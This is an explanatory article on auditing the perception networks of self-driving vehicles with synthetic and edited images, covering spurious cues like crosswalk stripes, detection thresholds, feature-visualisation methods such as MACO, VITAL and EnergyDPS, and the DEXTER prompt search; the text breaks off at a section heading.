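# Synthetic inputs for auditing vision systems before deployment, and what they predict about failures in autonomous driving

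## What a perception audit looks for, and why a test set is not enough

A perception audit examines the software that turns a self-driving vehicle's sensor data into a description of the road, to find faults before the vehicle goes into service. Some faults cause errors on recorded images, such as missing a cyclist or mistaking a bridge for a truck. Others stay hidden because the software recognizes an object by something that usually appears with it, and errs only when one appears without the other. Auditors can look for these hidden faults with synthetic inputs, which are images that a program has generated or altered for the purpose.

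### From a camera image to a driving decision

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical self-driving system as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) collect raw data. The perception module detects and classifies objects, identifies the drivable area and estimates the positions and speeds of other road users. A prediction module forecasts where those road users will go over the next several seconds. A planning module, or planner, works out a safe path for the vehicle, and a control layer converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. From camera images, the perception module produces class labels such as "pedestrian", rectangles around the detected objects, and the course of the lane markings. In this design the planner has no other access to the images, so if the perception module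 misses a pedestrian, the planner chooses a path as if that person were not there.

Newer systems have less clear boundaries between components. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a shift, well under way by 2024 and 2025, towards end-to-end networks that map raw sensor data directly to driving actions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a design somewhere between separate modules and a single end-to-end network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects, their meaning and "embeddings" (lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly). A later component generates trajectories from these outputs, and a separate onboard layer checks the trajectories. The company also prefers a few large models to separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, according to Waymo's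 *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

This makes auditing harder, because a large combined model may have no single output that represents "pedestrian". Academic researchers often study simpler, freely available networks that detect objects in one camera image at a time. Their findings may not apply to a vehicle with three kinds of sensor.

### Scores and thresholds

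For each object, a detection network outputs a box, a class and a score. The score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that increases with how strongly the network responds to the image as an instance of that class. It need not be a probability, though people often read it as one. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), for example, in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, fit an additional model to convert a detector's outputs into a calibrated probability that the object is real. Auditors also use "score" for the activation of a unit, meaning a single neuron or channel inside the network, because they can read that number too and look for images that raise it.

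The software keeps every detection whose score reaches a threshold and discards the rest. An evaluator then compares the remaining boxes with boxes that people have drawn. The usual measure of fit is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together, and a value of about one half or more counts as a match. A pedestrian without a matching box is a miss, and a box without a matching pedestrian is a false alarm. The miss rate is the fraction of all pedestrians present that the software misses. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares miss rates across groups of pedestrians at score thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

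The choice of threshold can matter as much as the network. In one street scene from *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the detector YOLOv5 missed the pedestrians on the right of the picture at a threshold of 80% but reported them in the same image at 50%. But lowering the threshold can produce many more false alarms. Taylor and colleagues set a detector's threshold on clear days to allow it to miss 20% of objects. At night, it missed 28 to 36% at that threshold, and lowering the threshold to get back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. A statement that a detector "misses pedestrians" is therefore incomplete without the threshold.

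### How a network comes to depend on a crosswalk

The network learns what a pedestrian looks like from images that developers collect and people label, not from a written description. A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, in small steps that reduce the error on those images. It searches for the weights θ that minimise the average of a loss ℓ(θ; x, y), where x is an image, y is its label and ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the label. Nothing in the formula restricts which visual patterns the network uses, so anything in the image that helps predict the label can lower the loss.

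*Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) divides those patterns into core features, which are always part of the object, and spurious features, which are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it. For a pedestrian, the outline of head, trunk and legs is a core feature. The painted stripes of a crosswalk are spurious, because pedestrians are often on or near them but the stripes are not part of a person. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the class. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) points out that water is spurious for the class "otter" but not for the class "lakeshore". Similarly, stripes are a core feature for a network that detects crosswalks.

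*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) reports that a pedestrian detector for autonomous driving gives higher scores when a crosswalk is in view. Reliance is the degree to which changing a cue changes the network's score on real images. To measure it, an auditor could take a photograph of a person on a crosswalk, remove the stripes, leave the person untouched and compare the two scores. If the score drops from 0.72 to 0.55, the effect of the stripes in that photograph is 0.17. The average effect over many photographs estimates the detector's reliance on the stripes.

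The detector's ordinary output shows none of this. Florez-Zela (2026) observes in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* that a bounding box does not show the image evidence behind it. A box whose score comes half from the stripes looks the same as one whose score comes entirely from the person.

### Why a matching test set does not expose the cue

Before release, developers check a network on a test set of labelled images held back from training. They usually split one collection of images at random, so the training and test images come from the same distribution. This catches a network that has memorised its training images, but does little to detect one that relies on a spurious cue, because a random split preserves the collection's regularities. If most pedestrians in the training images are near a crosswalk, most pedestrians in the test images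 will be too, and a detector that relies on the crosswalk's stripes scores well on both.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than chance, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures of the same kind could not have shown which rule the network was using.

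*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) uses the term "diagonal dataset" for data in which every cue predicts the label perfectly, so the data doesn't determine which cue a network learns to use. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that the problem of getting a network to use the intended cue has no solution when a diagonal dataset is the only information available.

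Road images are less extreme than this. Some pedestrians cross in the middle of the block, and a large test set will contain a few of them, but the overall miss rate hides how often the detector misses them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the pedestrians in a test set are near a crosswalk, and that the detector misses 2% of these and 40% of the others. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%, and the detector might well pass. In a district where only half of the pedestrians are near a crosswalk, the same detector misses 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%.

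An evaluator who suspects that a model relies on the crosswalk can split the test set into images with and without one and compare the miss rates. Wang and colleagues did something similar with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They sorted the images of each class by how strongly its spurious cues were present, and all 89 networks they tested did worse overall where the cues were weak. An evaluator may therefore be able to find this kind of failure with an existing test set, provided that they know which cue to sort by and the set has enough images where that cue is weak or absent. Gathering more images of the same kind has limited benefit because, Wang and colleagues argue, the cue stays just as correlated with the label in the larger collection.

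Average precision, the standard single-number measure of a detector, can hide a large rise in missed objects. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut objects out of everyday photographs and placed them on other natural backgrounds. The number of missed objects per image rose by 90% to 227% across five current detectors, but average precision fell far less. For the detector with the largest rise in misses, it fell by only 11%, in part because the detectors also raised fewer false alarms.

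Pasted objects can look odd, so Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on unedited photographs, which they sorted by how often each object normally occurs in that type of scene. In the least typical fifth, misses were 29 to 66% higher than in the middle fifth, the same direction as in the edited images. Misses were also 8 to 23% higher in the most typical fifth, so a more familiar setting did not always mean fewer misses. Objects in unusual scenes may also differ in other ways, such as being small or half hidden, and sorting the photographs cannot remove those differences.

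### Making the images that are missing

An auditor can photograph pedestrians away from crosswalks to test one cue, but can't feasibly do the same for hundreds of possible cues in every kind of light and weather. Some scenes, such as a child running out in front of a moving car, are too dangerous to stage. Singla and Feizi note that testing a suspected cue may require a new dataset of unusual images, such as cows on a beach.

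An auditor can instead synthesise the inputs. One way is to have a program repeatedly change an image's pixels to push a score as high as possible, which produces an optimised input. If stripes appear in an image optimised for "pedestrian", the auditor learns that stripes may be a cue without having to think of them beforehand. Another way is to start with a suspected cue, such as a crosswalk, and use an image generator to produce the same pedestrian with and without it, or to edit it out of a photograph. Both approaches supply images that a test set lacks, but no camera recorded those images, so the network may be responding to a flaw in the synthesis.

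### Five claims between an image and a failure on the road

Suppose that an auditor has a synthetic image in which painted stripes produce a high pedestrian score. To predict from it how often vehicles will fail, the auditor has to establish five claims:

1. The network responds to the cue: stripes raise the pedestrian score in at least some images.
2. The network uses the cue on real images: stripes also raise the score in ordinary photographs from the road.
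3. The cue causes errors: the detector misses people who are away from a crosswalk, or reports people on an empty one, because of the stripes.
4. The errors change the driving: the vehicle brakes late, or brakes for nobody.
5. They do so at a known rate: so many times per kilometre or per hour of real driving.

Each claim can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence. A single synthetic image may be enough to show that the system responds to stripes. It is weak evidence that the system uses them in real images, because an optimised input can be very different from anything a vehicle's camera will record. To test that, the auditor needs real photographs in which only the stripes have been changed.

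Reliance on a cue can be harmless. With a threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian whose score drops from 0.90 to 0.70 without the stripes is still detected, while one whose score drops from 0.55 to 0.35 is missed. To show that reliance causes errors, auditors therefore have to count misses and false alarms with and without the cue, at the threshold the vehicle uses. Li and colleagues state explicitly that their method reveals such dependencies and leaves it to others to judge whether they are harmful.

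Whether a perception error affects the driving depends on where it happens and how long it lasts. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, argue that missing someone in a distant crowd matters less than missing someone directly in front of the vehicle. They calculate that an automatic emergency brake needs about 22 metres at 30 km/h, and treat clearly visible pedestrians within that distance as a separate category. Duration matters because a detector has many chances to detect an object as the vehicle approaches. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, therefore describe dangerous errors as patterns over a stretch of driving, such as failing to detect objects within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames. Lidar or radar may also detect a person the camera network has missed.

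For these reasons, accuracy on still images is a poor guide to behaviour. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that the measures developers use to optimise perception may be only weakly related to planning. Evidence about driving has to come from tests in which the network's outputs steer a real or simulated vehicle. Waymo notes that replayed recordings are inadequate because the recorded traffic does not respond to what the vehicle does.

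The rate depends on exposure, which no image contains. Exposure here means how often a vehicle meets a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, at close range and in poor light, per kilometre or per hour. This part is easily left out of safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to justify that a vehicle is acceptably safe. Salay and colleagues examined an earlier safety case template with sample claims that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template offered no argument for how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

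## Optimising an image to raise a network's score

Activation maximisation is the search for an optimised input. A feature visualisation is an image produced this way to show people what a class or a single unit responds to.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, point out two limits of a simpler method, which is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones with the highest scores. The collection may not include the most informative images, and a photograph doesn't show which of its contents affected the score. If a picture of a lawn mower on grass gets a high score for "lawn mower", the grass may or may not have contributed. Their optimised image for "lawn mower" contained grass, which made them more confident that the network had learned to use it.

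### How the search works

The search is a form of gradient ascent and closely resembles training. In training, the algorithm changes the weights to suit the images. In activation maximisation the weights stay fixed and the algorithm changes the pixels:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and read the score s(x).
3. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the image. This is a list with one number for every pixel value, which gives the rate at which the score would change if that value rose slightly.
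4. Change every pixel value by a small amount in proportion to its gradient: x ← x + η ∂s/∂x, where η is the step size.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

If the red value of a pixel has a gradient of 0.3 and the step size is 0.1, that value rises by 0.03. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and all of them change at once. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) runs 1,000 rounds for each image. The procedure climbs to a local peak in the score, which may not be the highest, so different starting noise can lead to a different image.

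The auditor also has to choose which number to maximise. Classification networks usually compute a raw score for each class and then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) maximises the raw score, because a search can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of other classes. For example, if the only classes are "pedestrian" and "cyclist" and both have a raw score of 2, the probability of "pedestrian" is 50%. Changing the image so that the cyclist score falls to −3 while the pedestrian score stays at 2 raises that probability to 99%, even though the image contains nothing more like a pedestrian than before.

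Most of this research uses networks that assign a single class to an everyday photograph. A pedestrian detector outputs a separate score for each of many boxes, so an auditor would also have to decide which box's score to raise.

### Why the plain search produces noise

Without further constraints, this search usually ends in an image that looks like coloured static but has a very high score. This happens because an image has so many pixels that small changes to each can add up to a large change in the score. Simonyan and colleagues note that close to any given image, the score is roughly a weighted sum of the pixel values, s(x) ≈ w·x + b, where the weights w are the gradient. If an image has 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, then shifting every value by 0.01, up or down according to the sign of its weight, would be barely noticeable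 to a person but would raise the score by about 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15.

The weights of neighbouring pixels need not be similar, so the shifts form a speckle. Zhu and Cangelosi describe this as a mismatch of frequencies. Natural images consist mainly of low frequencies, meaning brightness and colour that vary gradually, whereas the gradient often has large high-frequency components, which vary from one pixel to the next. The network's sensitivity to these high-frequency changes also makes adversarial examples possible, in which a tiny change to a photograph causes a wrong classification.

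The static does reveal something true about the network, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know about crosswalks. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty from the score:

x* = arg max [ s(x) − λR(x) ]

Here the penalty R(x) is large for unnatural images, and λ sets its weight. The search returns static when λ is zero, and as λ becomes very large it returns whatever image has the smallest penalty, regardless of the network. The penalty is one kind of image prior, which is any constraint or model that keeps an optimised input close to natural images.

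### Four ways to keep the image natural

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues described activation maximisation in a 2009 technical report. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and penalised the squared length of the image, the sum of its squared pixel values. This penalty stops pixel values from growing without limit but does little to reduce speckle, because a checkerboard of bright and dark pixels gets the same penalty as two smooth patches made up of the same values.

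Smoothness penalties target the checkerboard directly. Total variation, for example, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Other researchers blurred the image slightly at every step. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) review these methods in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* and object that they also suppress real detail, including edges. This is a drawback when looking for painted stripes, which consist almost entirely of edges.

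Random transformations, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka used in 2015, preserve edges. At each step the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image a little before it computes the score, so the search favours images whose score stays high on average under these changes. Moving the image by a pixel or two tends to remove the effect of static that depends on exact pixel positions, but not the effect of a picture of a pedestrian.

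In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues restricted the search to images that a second network can produce. This generator network turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image, and was trained to produce images resembling ImageNet photographs. The search changes the code y and leaves the generator G and the network under study fixed. It maximises s(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, where s is the score, by passing the gradient back through the image to the code. The resulting images were far more realistic than earlier ones, but their quality fell as the design of the network under study became less like that of CaffeNet, whose features the generator had learned to turn back into images. The researchers found no correlation between an image's score and how recognisable it was, and they chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images.

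A generator may add features to an image that do not raise the network's score, which is a serious problem in an audit. If the image shows a pedestrian on a crosswalk, the crosswalk may be there because it raises the score, or because the generator learned from photographs in which pedestrians and crosswalks appear together. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the network's contribution from the generator's. The same doubt applies to the grass under the lawn mower, because Nguyen and colleagues' generator had learned from ImageNet too.

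In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert avoided using a learned generator by adjusting waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, and the Fourier transform gives the magnitude (strength) and phase (position) of each one. Their program amplifies the coarse waves, so a single step tends to alter broad areas of the image. They combined this with about a dozen random transformations.

### Fixing the magnitudes

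The Fourier method worked on the networks of its time but not on later, deeper ones. Fel and colleagues used it to optimise images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a newer type of network. The resulting images had much more high-frequency energy than natural photographs, which the researchers had not seen with older networks.

MACO sets the magnitude of every wave to its average over a large set of natural images, so the search can change only the phases. This rules out an excess of fine detail, halves the number of values to optimise, and removes the need to choose λ. Fixing the magnitudes should make the image only slightly less recognisable, because people recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO still uses two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

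To test the method, Fel and colleagues showed 174 people optimised images for a class, followed by two copies of a photograph with a different part covered in each. Participants had to say which copy would get the higher score. This test is useful for auditing because it measures whether people can predict the network's behaviour on something close to a real photograph. People who had seen MACO's images did significantly better than those who had seen images from the Fourier method. The Fourier group did not differ significantly from a group that had seen no optimised images.

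When Fel and colleagues removed the two random transformations and a mask that hides unimportant areas, the average score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images became less like natural photographs. The highest-scoring image is therefore not the one that best represents what a camera might see, so an auditor has to balance score against realism.

Fel and colleagues also warn that revealing a spurious feature may require an image whose spectrum differs from that of natural images. This could matter for crosswalks, whose evenly spaced stripes concentrate energy in a few frequencies. MACO can't raise the energy at those frequencies above the average for natural photographs, however strongly the network responds to stripes.

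The search can also start from a photograph instead of noise. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) does this and compares pixel, Fourier and MACO versions on InceptionV1, an older network. The Fourier and MACO versions both changed the photographs in meaningful ways. The MACO version kept the starting photograph's magnitudes fixed and gave slightly noisier images with less contrast. The researchers suspect that MACO is too restrictive for this purpose.

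### VITAL: matching the activations of real photographs

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) look for an image whose activations inside the network have the same distribution as those of real reference photographs, rather than one that maximises the score. They note that images optimised for the score often repeat a motif many times, since twenty dog faces can excite a unit more than one does. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs of that class. For an inner unit, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most.

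The program compares activations by sorting them. Suppose one channel of the network has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the image under construction, while a reference photograph gives 2, 0 and 4. The program matches the two sets by rank, with the highest reference value as the target for the highest activation, so the targets for 5, 1 and 3 are 4, 0 and 2. The loss is the average squared difference, which here is 1, and the search changes the pixels to reduce it. With several references, the program first averages their sorted values. An image with twenty dog faces has a large loss because it has too many high activations. The loss doesn't depend on where the high values are, however, and Görgün and colleagues found that VITAL has trouble with complex spatial arrangements, as in its image of an ambulance.

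VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than those from the other methods. Görgün and colleagues gave images made for ResNet50, a widely used classifier, to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. CLIP's top choice among 1,000 classes was correct for 67% of VITAL's images, close to its 69% on real photographs. It was correct for 30% of images from DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses activation statistics, 13% from MACO and 7% from the Fourier method.

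MACO had done much better in its own developers' tests. Six other classifiers each recognised between 82% and 97% of the images that Fel and colleagues made for a related network. In Görgün and colleagues' tests, even ResNet50 recognised only 29% of the MACO images made for it. The two teams used different networks and image sizes, so results for these methods seem to depend heavily on the settings.

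Görgün and colleagues also ran two user studies. In a study with 58 people, participants gave VITAL's images higher marks for how well they fitted a class name or a set of reference photographs. When they had to describe an image without being told the class, their descriptions of VITAL's images were also closer to the right answer. The second study had 42 participants and repeated the covered-photograph task. The differences there were smaller:

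| Method | Correct, class units | Correct, inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not applicable |
| MACO | 93% | 89% |
| Fourier | 90% | 87% |

VITAL has a large lead in recognisability, but it leads by only a few percentage points when people have to predict what the network will do. The prediction task covered only four classes and nine inner units, and Görgün and colleagues report no result for people who saw no optimised images.

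For an audit, the main difficulty with VITAL is its reference photographs. If most of the pedestrian photographs show a crosswalk and the network has units that respond to stripes, matching the activations will put stripes in the image, even if those units don't affect the pedestrian score. Görgün and colleagues found that contaminating the references with 20 photographs from outside the class lowered CLIP's accuracy from 67% to 47%, though the network under study had not changed.

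Görgün and colleagues recognise that an inner unit responding to a bird's beak might seem to respond to grass. To address this, they multiply each activation by its relevance to the unit before matching. They calculate relevance using layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the unit and divides its activation among the earlier units that contributed to it. The standard version of VITAL omits this weighting for classes. When they added it for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image concentrated on the cap and lost other parts that help people recognise a mushroom. They describe this as a trade-off between ease of understanding and faithfulness to the network. An auditor looking for spurious cues should probably prefer faithfulness and use the relevance weights.

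### Sampling many images instead of one

All of these methods aim for a single best image, or a few. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the better object of study is a whole distribution of images:

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

Here p(x) is the probability density of x among natural images, s(x) is the score, and β sets how strongly the score counts. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". When β = 0, q is the distribution of natural images. As β increases, images with high scores become more common in q, but an image that is very improbable under p stays rare unless its score is high enough to compensate.

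Suppose that 90% of natural images score 0, 9% score 1 and 1% score 3. With β = 1, the program multiplies these shares by 1, e and e³ and rescales them to total 100%, which gives 67%, 18% and 15%. With β = 2, the shares are 16%, 12% and 72%.

The exponential formula suits an auditor who wants a set of images with an average score of at least m that otherwise resembles natural images as closely as possible. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. Zhou and colleagues show that the formula gives the smallest divergence among distributions that meet this score requirement, provided that some β gives an average score of exactly m. A higher m requires a higher β.

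#### The trouble with a cut-off

An alternative is to show the auditor every natural image that scores above a cut-off, which is separate from the detector's own threshold. Very high scores are rare, so most of the selected images are only just above the cut-off, and a small change in it alters much of the selection.

If scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, raising the cut-off from 3.0 to 3.1 removes 28% of the selected images and raises their average score from about 3.28 to 3.38. The exponential version can produce the same increase by shifting only about 4% of the probability, according to formulas that Zhou and colleagues derive. The KL divergence from the looser selection to the stricter one is infinite, because the looser one contains images that the stricter one excludes. Two auditors with slightly different cut-offs could therefore look at noticeably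 different sets of images and reach different conclusions about the same unit.

#### Why the best image can be untypical

If the penalty is used to model the natural-image distribution, so that p(x) is proportional to exp(−λR(x)), then with β = 1 the image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) is the point where q is highest. In many dimensions, the point of highest density can be very unlike a typical sample. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a normal distribution in d dimensions. Its density is highest at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √d. The probability that a sample falls within half that distance is at most exp(−9d/64), which is less than 10⁻⁶¹ for 1,000 dimensions. An optimised image can likewise have the highest density and still resemble almost nothing in the distribution it is supposed to represent.

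#### EnergyDPS

To draw samples from q, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, also estimates what the finished image will look like, computes the score of that estimate, and moves the current noisy image in the direction that raises the score. Exact sampling would require knowing how q changes at every level of noise, which nobody can compute in general, so the samples only approximate q.

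Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. They optimised images to raise the scores of features, which are learned combinations of units, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. For 100 features, four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a common concept on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced the images. All four gave EnergyDPS a higher average than MACO, but the size of the gap varied widely. One person gave averages of 2.90 and 2.77, and another gave 3.57 and 1.02. EnergyDPS took 96 seconds to make an image and MACO took 48, while a search through ImageNet took over an hour.

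One of their cases, a feature that responded to tennis, is directly relevant to spurious cues. Lower-scoring samples showed green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often with no clear ball. As the score rose, a tennis ball came to dominate the image and the surroundings became more varied. Someone who looked only at the highest-scoring images would have concluded that the feature detects tennis balls and missed its response to the court. A pedestrian detector could behave the same way, with a crosswalk raising the score in ordinary scenes but disappearing from the most extreme images. This is only one example, but it suggests that auditors should sample at several values of β, including some that give scores typical of real photographs.

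The samples also depend on the diffusion model used in place of p. When Zhou and colleagues switched to one trained only on faces, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They acknowledge that a natural-image prior can miss evidence that affects the network's output but doesn't look natural.

### A two-feature example

Simonyan and colleagues use a linear score to introduce some of their ideas, and a version with only two features is simple enough to solve by hand. Let a be the strength of the person pattern in an image and b the strength of the crosswalk pattern, and suppose that the network's pedestrian score is

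s = 2a + 1.5b

The crosswalk is a spurious cue with a weight of 1.5. The penalty is half the squared length, R = ½(a² + b²), with λ = 1. The search maximises 2a + 1.5b − ½(a² + b²), whose gradient is (2 − a, 1.5 − b). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.5, it moves to (1, 0.75), (1.5, 1.125) and (1.75, 1.3125), and approaches (2, 1.5), where the gradient is zero. Without the penalty, a and b would grow indefinitely.

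The optimised image contains a strong person pattern and a strong crosswalk pattern, so it correctly reveals that the network responds to the crosswalk. Now suppose that the detector reports a pedestrian when the score is at least 1.8, and consider some ordinary scenes:

| Scene | (a, b) | Score | Result at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear person, no crosswalk | (1, 0) | 2.0 | found |
| Crosswalk alone | (0, 1) | 1.5 | no false alarm |
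| Dim person, no crosswalk | (0.7, 0) | 1.4 | missed |
| Dim person on a crosswalk | (0.7, 1) | 2.9 | found |

The crosswalk cue doesn't affect whether the detector finds a clear person, and it causes no false alarm on an empty crosswalk. The fault affects only dim people, whom the detector finds on a crosswalk and misses elsewhere. If the developers lower the threshold to 1.3, the detector finds dim people in both places but also reports a pedestrian on every empty crosswalk. The optimised image is (2, 1.5) at either threshold, because the search doesn't use the threshold. The image also doesn't show how many dim people a vehicle will meet away from a crosswalk.

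If p is proportional to exp(−R), samples from q scatter around the point (2β, 1.5β). They show more variety than a single image, but they contain no more information about the threshold or about how often each scene occurs on the road.

A more realistic prior can make the image less informative about the network. Suppose a second network has the score s = 2a, which doesn't depend on crosswalks. Under the same penalty as before, the optimum is (2, 0), and the image correctly contains no crosswalk. But people and crosswalks tend to appear together. The penalty R = ⅔(a² − ab + b²) reflects this, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two patterns, and it moves the optimum to (2, 1). The image now shows a crosswalk that the network doesn't respond to. A generator or diffusion model trained on street photographs can have the same effect. To tell the two networks apart, the auditor has to keep the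 person the same and change only the crosswalk. Adding one unit of crosswalk raises the first network's score by 1.5 and doesn't change the second's.

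## Generating and editing realistic images to test a suspected cue

An auditor who wants to change a crosswalk without changing the pedestrian needs a tool that can generate or edit a realistic street scene. Text-to-image diffusion models generate an image from a short written description, called a prompt, and related models edit an existing photograph according to a written instruction. Auditors can use both kinds of model to search for unsuspected cues or to test one they already suspect.

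### DEXTER: a search over words

Pixel optimisation ends with an image that a person has to interpret. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search for a sentence instead, so part of the result is already in words. Their program works as follows:

1. Start with a sentence that has several blanks, such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___".
2. Let BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, choose a word for each blank. A list of 768 adjustable numbers in front of the sentence influences its choices.
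3. Give the completed sentence to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, which generates an image.
4. Run the image through the network under study. If the network gives the target class a probability p, the loss is −log p, which falls from 2.3 to 0.1 as p rises from 0.1 to 0.9. For a single unit, the loss is the activation with its sign reversed.
5. Pass the gradient of the loss back through the image generator and BERT to the 768 numbers, adjust them to reduce the loss, and go back to step 2.

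Only those numbers change, while BERT, the image generator and the network under study stay fixed. Choosing a word is all-or-nothing and has no gradient, so DEXTER uses a standard approximation that treats the choice as gradual when computing the gradient. DEXTER can use only words that BERT shares with the image generator's text encoder, so a cue that has no common name is hard for it to find.

The gradient travels so far that it is very weak when it arrives. To compensate, the program records which word has had the lowest average loss in each blank and adds a second loss that pushes BERT towards that word. The network assigned 75% of the resulting images to the target class with the second loss, but only 12% without it.

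To write a report on a class, the program collects 50 images that the network assigned to that class. GPT-4o mini, a language model that can process images, captions each one. A second copy of the model then receives the captions, but not the images or the network's scores, and describes which features the network seems to use and whether it looks biased.

### What DEXTER found

The clearest example comes from Waterbirds, a standard dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. For a classifier trained on it, none of DEXTER's eight words named a bird. They were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for "landbird", and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for "waterbird".

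Carnemolla and colleagues then used these words to sort the collection's pictures by background, and trained a new classifier to do well on every combination of bird and background. Its accuracy on the worst combination was 90.5%, against 62.6% after ordinary training. The same method reached 89.9% when it used the collection's true background labels. The words were therefore enough to find the groups of pictures on which the ordinary classifier failed.

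A second example is the ImageNet class "dog sled". Singla and Feizi had earlier labelled each of the five units that contribute most to each class as core or spurious, and all five for "dog sled" were spurious. Carnemolla and colleagues generated images and words for these five units and found that none included a sled. The network can apparently recognise a dog sled largely from what usually surrounds one. The existing labels had already revealed this fault, but DEXTER made the units much easier to understand. A direct test would be to edit the sled out of real photographs and check whether the network still classifies them as "dog sled".

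The researchers also compared four ways of writing a prompt for a class. They took 15 classes whose five strongest units were all spurious and 15 whose five were all core, generated 100 images per class with each kind of prompt, and counted how many the network assigned to the target class:

| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
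| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

Over all 30 classes, DEXTER averaged 75.4 and the class name alone averaged 64.7. Almost all of the gain came from the spurious classes, where naming the object often fails to trigger the network and adding the right surroundings helps. But this count measures how well a prompt triggers a class, not how often an auditor who reads the prompt would name the right cue.

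DiffExplainer, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, adjusts the numerical encoding of the prompt directly, so its search produces no readable words. In one study, 100 people compared images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with the areas of real photographs that had activated a unit. They more often saw a similar meaning or context in DEXTER's images, and a similar shape, texture or colour in DiffExplainer's. Searching over words may therefore be worse at finding cues that are purely visual patterns.

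DEXTER takes about ten minutes to optimise the prompt for one class, and another 15 seconds to generate 100 images and write the report. All 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about a week. A driving detector has far fewer classes, so running time is unlikely to prevent its use there. However, Carnemolla and colleagues tested only classifiers.

#### Whether the report describes the network

Because a language model could fill its report with plausible guesses, Carnemolla and colleagues tested the most important cue from each of the 30 reports by adding it to the prompt "a picture of a [class name]". The average count rose from 64.7 to 81.1. The count rose for 20 classes, stayed at 100 for seven and fell for three. The largest drop was 17, for "rifle", after they added "individuals in dark clothing".

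This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the effect comes from the network or the image generator. For "hockey puck" the count rose from 0 to 79. The network may rely on the surroundings of a hockey game, or the generator may have failed to draw a recognisable puck until the prompt supplied some context. Only an edit that leaves the puck unchanged can distinguish these explanations.

### DiG-IN: editing a photograph to change one unit

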